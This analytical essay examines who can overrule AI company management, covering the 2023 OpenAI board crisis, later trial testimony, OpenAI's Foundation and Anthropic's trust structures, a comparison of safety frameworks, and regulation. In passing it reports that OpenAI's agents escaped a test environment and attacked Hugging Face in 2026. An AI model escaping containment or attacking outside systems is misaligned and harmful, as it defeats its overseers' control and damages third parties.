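Skeet also criticised Altman for pursuing other businesses and not staying close enough to his board. She was harder on Toner's academic paper, which she considered a breach of the duty of loyalty, and thought Toner should have resigned before writing it. Sutskever took a similar view of the paper and at one point supported Toner's removal. But directors of a charity owe their loyalty to its purpose, so criticising the company is not automatically disloyal. The stronger complaint is that the paper made it easy for Altman's side to portray the conflict as a personal feud.

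### What later testimony added about Altman's candour

Hagey's reporting, as *OpenAI #12* summarises it, supplied the specific allegations that the board's announcement had lacked. Altman told the directors that OpenAI's joint safety board, which reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. He also did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and made for tax reasons. Mowshowitz's main charge, that Altman lied to force out a director, concerns Toner. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, when McCauley had said no such thing.

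At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, and that he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Toner testified that there was no single cause, and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*).

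Sutskever's evidence had weaknesses. He had taken most of his screenshots from Murati and had not checked her allegations with the other people they concerned, including the lawyer whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported. He said in his deposition that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Murati's testimony partly makes up for this, because she was describing what Altman had told her.

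A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that Altman replied on his blog that he was conflict-averse and not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". He admitted poor conduct there but not dishonesty, and in court he said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

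Neither the jury nor the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ruled on whether Altman had misled his board. The jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so it never reached the merits, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed*. The judge said she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot because the evidence on timing was so substantial, according to Fortune (2026).

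### Would a better-explained firing have held?

If the reporting is right, the directors had a much clearer case than the one they made. They could have announced that the chief executive had told them the safety board had approved three features when it had approved only one. They could also have published the records and warned Murati and Nadella beforehand. The staff would have found it harder to complain about missing evidence, and Microsoft would have risked more of its reputation by hiring Altman two days later. Even if only half the staff had been willing to stay, the directors would have had a working company and a much stronger position in the negotiations.

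The best evidence against this hopeful view is that Murati and Sutskever both ended up supporting Altman's return, even though they knew the case against him better than almost anyone. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and Sutskever had written it up. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his equity. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. If their accounts are accurate, neither greed nor ignorance of the board's reasons explains why the board lost them.

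A bank run may be a better comparison. Depositors who think their bank is sound will still withdraw their money if they expect everyone else to do so. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who thought Altman deserved to be fired had little reason to stay at a company whose staff were about to leave, and Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could easily have continued under another chief executive if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. Murati thinks it would probably have collapsed without him. They could both be right, because the danger of collapse came largely from people expecting it.

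This makes the first few hours very important. If Murati had known the board's plan and endorsed it to the staff on Friday, more of them might have expected the company to survive, and so stayed. The directors' mistakes therefore probably contributed a lot to their defeat. But those mistakes did so much damage because the staff could leave together and Microsoft could hire them, and a more skilful board would have faced the same threat.

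If the board had fired the chief executive on clear safety grounds and explained its reasons well, the decision would have had a reasonable chance of holding, particularly if a capable successor had promised to keep the business going. The employees' shares could then have kept most of their value. An order to stop work on a profitable model would be harder to sustain, because the staff and Microsoft would lose money even if they fully believed the board's explanation.

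## Whether later company structures give a board more power

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Both companies now have more detailed rules about who can overrule management than OpenAI had in 2023. These rules show who holds legal control, but practical control is harder to judge because it depends on what staff and funders would do in a dispute, and neither structure has yet faced one in public.

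### OpenAI's Foundation and its special shares

In the restructuring, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26 percent of the company, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Microsoft received about 27 percent, so the Foundation's control does not come from the size of its stake.

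That control comes from a special class of stock, Class N. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, that Class N gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. It also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's articles do not define. The Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and keep both powers. Bracy and Aguilar are campaigners with EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups that has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks before it sells shares to the public. But Stokel-Walker goes further than they do on control of the board, saying that the Foundation can appoint and remove every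 director under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general.

The chief executive or a designated alternative still decides whether to release a model, after an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

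This power looks easier to use than the one the directors tried in 2023. A committee that blocks one model leaves the chief executive in place and the rest of the business running, so employees have less reason to fear that the company will collapse. The advantage shrinks if OpenAI's revenue depends on the blocked model.

Most of the people who would have to use the Foundation's powers also help run the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October 2026, lists 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The memorandum had given OpenAI a year to add a director who served only the Foundation, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline.

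The campaigners suspect a public relations move, because OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. They may be right, but Christiano's vote counts the same whatever the motive. The bigger limit is the overlap between the two boards. If the company's board approves something and the Foundation's full board has to review it, nine of the 11 reviewers will be judging their own decision.

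Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the charity better than earlier proposals, under which it would mainly have handed out grants. She also said that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The report card adds that some directors have money in OpenAI's business partners. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. A director can gain from OpenAI's growth this way without owning a stake in it, and the 2023 limits on directors' stakes in the partnership did not address that conflict.

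OpenAI says the restructuring kept the nonprofit in control and gave it a stake that will pay for more charitable work as the company grows. The stake is a real benefit, but it gives the Foundation a reason to avoid halting anything. Bracy writes that the company's valuation could reach $1 trillion, which would make a 26 percent stake worth $260 billion. Directors who stopped an important model might give up billions of dollars meant for charity.

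### Who can hold OpenAI to its promises

No public official backed OpenAI's directors when they fired Altman in 2023. The Foundation has since made written commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the restructuring because they supervise charities. California's approval depended on the Foundation continuing to operate as a genuine nonprofit under charitable trust law. According to the report card, the memorandum also requires the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources. Another coalition, Not For Private Gain, has questioned whether a handful of part-time directors can do the committee's job.

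These officials don't need shares or the support of OpenAI's employees to act. California's attorney general has confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that an investigation of OpenAI is under way, and the office is also looking into the Hugging Face attack. An attorney general can enforce a promise about who sits on a board or what a committee may do. It would be much harder to prove that a committee with full powers should have used them on a particular model.

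A private lawsuit has already failed. In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission that his donations had supported, and he asked the court to remove Altman from the board. On 18 May 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, which left open whether OpenAI had broken its duty to the charity. California's attorney general had declined to join the case and later negotiated the memorandum. The strongest public check on OpenAI is therefore an agreement that the same officials could agree to change.

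Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. Funders could bring this about by offering less for the shares, without making threats as they did in 2023.

The staff could still leave, and nothing in the memorandum stops a rival from hiring them all. They also have more at stake than in 2023, because the restructuring replaced capped profit rights with ordinary shares in a company now worth many times more.

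### Ben & Jerry's and the case for an off switch

Fried also said that OpenAI's current directors are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He meant this as a criticism, because he fears that such directors are free to do great damage to investors and to their own cause. Klein had almost the opposite worry, that they are too weak to stop a company.

His main example, from a paper with Idan Reiter, is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever holdings, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion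 in the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had been trying to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and Altman stayed. They count only three companies that have ever given mission guardians this kind of power over investors, so the evidence for the pattern is limited. The Ben & Jerry's case also supports Klein at least as well as it supports Fried, because the independent directors had a legal right to protect the mission and the owner still got around them within about a year.

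Fried prefers the arrangement at Anthropic, the third company, because, as he described it in June 2026, a large enough majority of investors could end the guardians' role. He argued that guardians who know this will avoid going too far, and that investors will have less reason to fight them. That may make the arrangement last longer, but it also means the guardians are weakest when investors most want to remove them.

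### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for years and was never a charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of investors, elects a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose power over the board would grow in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, present it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance".

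Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, sets out who can vote on what:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes, including elections for the other directors | None |
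| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public shareholders and others | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9 percent | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Class N shares give the OpenAI Foundation its control, but shares with the same name leave Anthropic's partners with almost no vote. Those partners include Amazon and Google (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

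Public investors cannot outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all their shares. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the public's votes. They lose that share once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

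This protects Anthropic from its shareholders much more than from its managers. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders control the election of the other three, two of which Dario and Daniela Amodei held before the offering. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. Because the trust had not used its power to fill that seat, the three directors it had chosen could not outvote the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie.

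The trustees' own role is also narrow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, give advice and can replace directors they are unhappy with. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed four days before it filed the prospectus. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

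It is less clear who could stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on releases. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. OpenAI's arrangement therefore provides a stronger legal power to halt a release. Anthropic's trust, however, has fewer obvious conflicts of interest, because its trustees do not sit on the company's board.

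The trustees' expertise also affects what they can judge. As of October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with this experience may be well placed to judge whether executives are honest and competent, which was the issue in 2023, but they would need help to judge whether a model is dangerous.

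### Who can overrule or enforce Anthropic's trust

The lawyers for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust wrote in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers, as a failsafe against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes them to argue that outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had. The post also quotes them as saying that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can enforce the trust agreement. The trust is supposed to restrain these same parties, so they are poorly suited to defend it.

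The duty to balance profit against the public benefit has a similar weakness. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own a minimum stake can sue to enforce it. Members of the public cannot sue Anthropic for neglecting humanity's interests, and no attorney general supervises the company as a charity.

Anthropic's share offering seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders do so if the employees agree. The employees would vote through Class E, which exists for certain protected matters. They would therefore have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had none and won by threatening to leave.

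This could favour the trust, because employees who joined for the mission might refuse to help the founders weaken it, and a formal vote is calmer than a mass resignation. But OpenAI had attracted idealists too, and almost all of them sided with their chief executive. If Anthropic's trust removed directors to stop a release that the founders and staff both wanted, they could use legal means to defeat the trust as well as threaten to leave.

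Anthropic's funders have gained leverage that does not depend on voting rights. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent, while Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose funding if a halt reduced its sales enough.

Anthropic is better placed to absorb this than OpenAI was. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash. It could easily survive a short pause, but a long one would leave it paying for computers it had expected to fund with revenue from future models.

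### What twelve companies promise about their boards

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in having a guardian at all. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the safety policies of 12 AI companies, which describe how each company will identify and control catastrophic risks. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a reason and a suggested improvement for every score.

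The median company scored 18 percent overall. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means much of the gap comes from measures that at least one competitor had already promised.

Only three companies scored above 10 percent for risk oversight by a board committee. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 percent. OpenAI's policy lets its board reverse management's decisions, and Naver's gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. Anthropic scored 25 percent because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no dedicated risk committee at the time. On a separate criterion, oversight by a body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75 percent for its trust and ten companies scored zero. At most of the companies,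 the chief executive could decide whether to go ahead without much challenge from the board.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. OpenAI's history shows why this matters, because the company would probably have scored well in 2023, when its board had sweeping written powers.

The study's findings about information may be more useful than its scores for boards. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, promised no internal audit of how they manage AI risk. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A committee can use its power to halt a release only if it knows that something is wrong. Toner testified that OpenAI's directors could not rely on what Altman told them. An independent audit would have given them another source of information.

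The policies also let competition lower the standard, since both OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to take rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. That reasoning can be sound for one company, but if every lab follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Even a board that enforced such a policy faithfully would then let its company lower its safeguards in response to competitors.

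### Enforcement from outside

Some governments now enforce these policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Fining companies for breaking their own promises may also encourage them to promise less. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to add shutdown controls and independent audits to the law.

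The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a safety framework. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company earning $16.8 billion a quarter, 3 percent of a year's turnover is about $2 billion, and losing access to the European market could cost far more.

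On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, as part of a consumer protection investigation. The investigation could lead to penalties, but it does not give the commission a general power to approve models before release.

Outside rules have an advantage over any company structure because they also bind other companies. In 2023 OpenAI's employees could escape their board's decision by moving to Microsoft and continuing the same work. If the European Commission bars a dangerous model from the market, moving the team to another company does not help, because the new employer has to follow the same rules. A board that wants to stop a release could also tell its staff and investors that the law requires it, which is easier to defend than its own judgement about the mission.

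The regulator still has to find the danger in time and be willing to act. Europe's regulatory power over its market may also do little about a model that a company uses only inside its laboratories in the United States. In that case, the decision to stop may still depend on the company's executives and directors.
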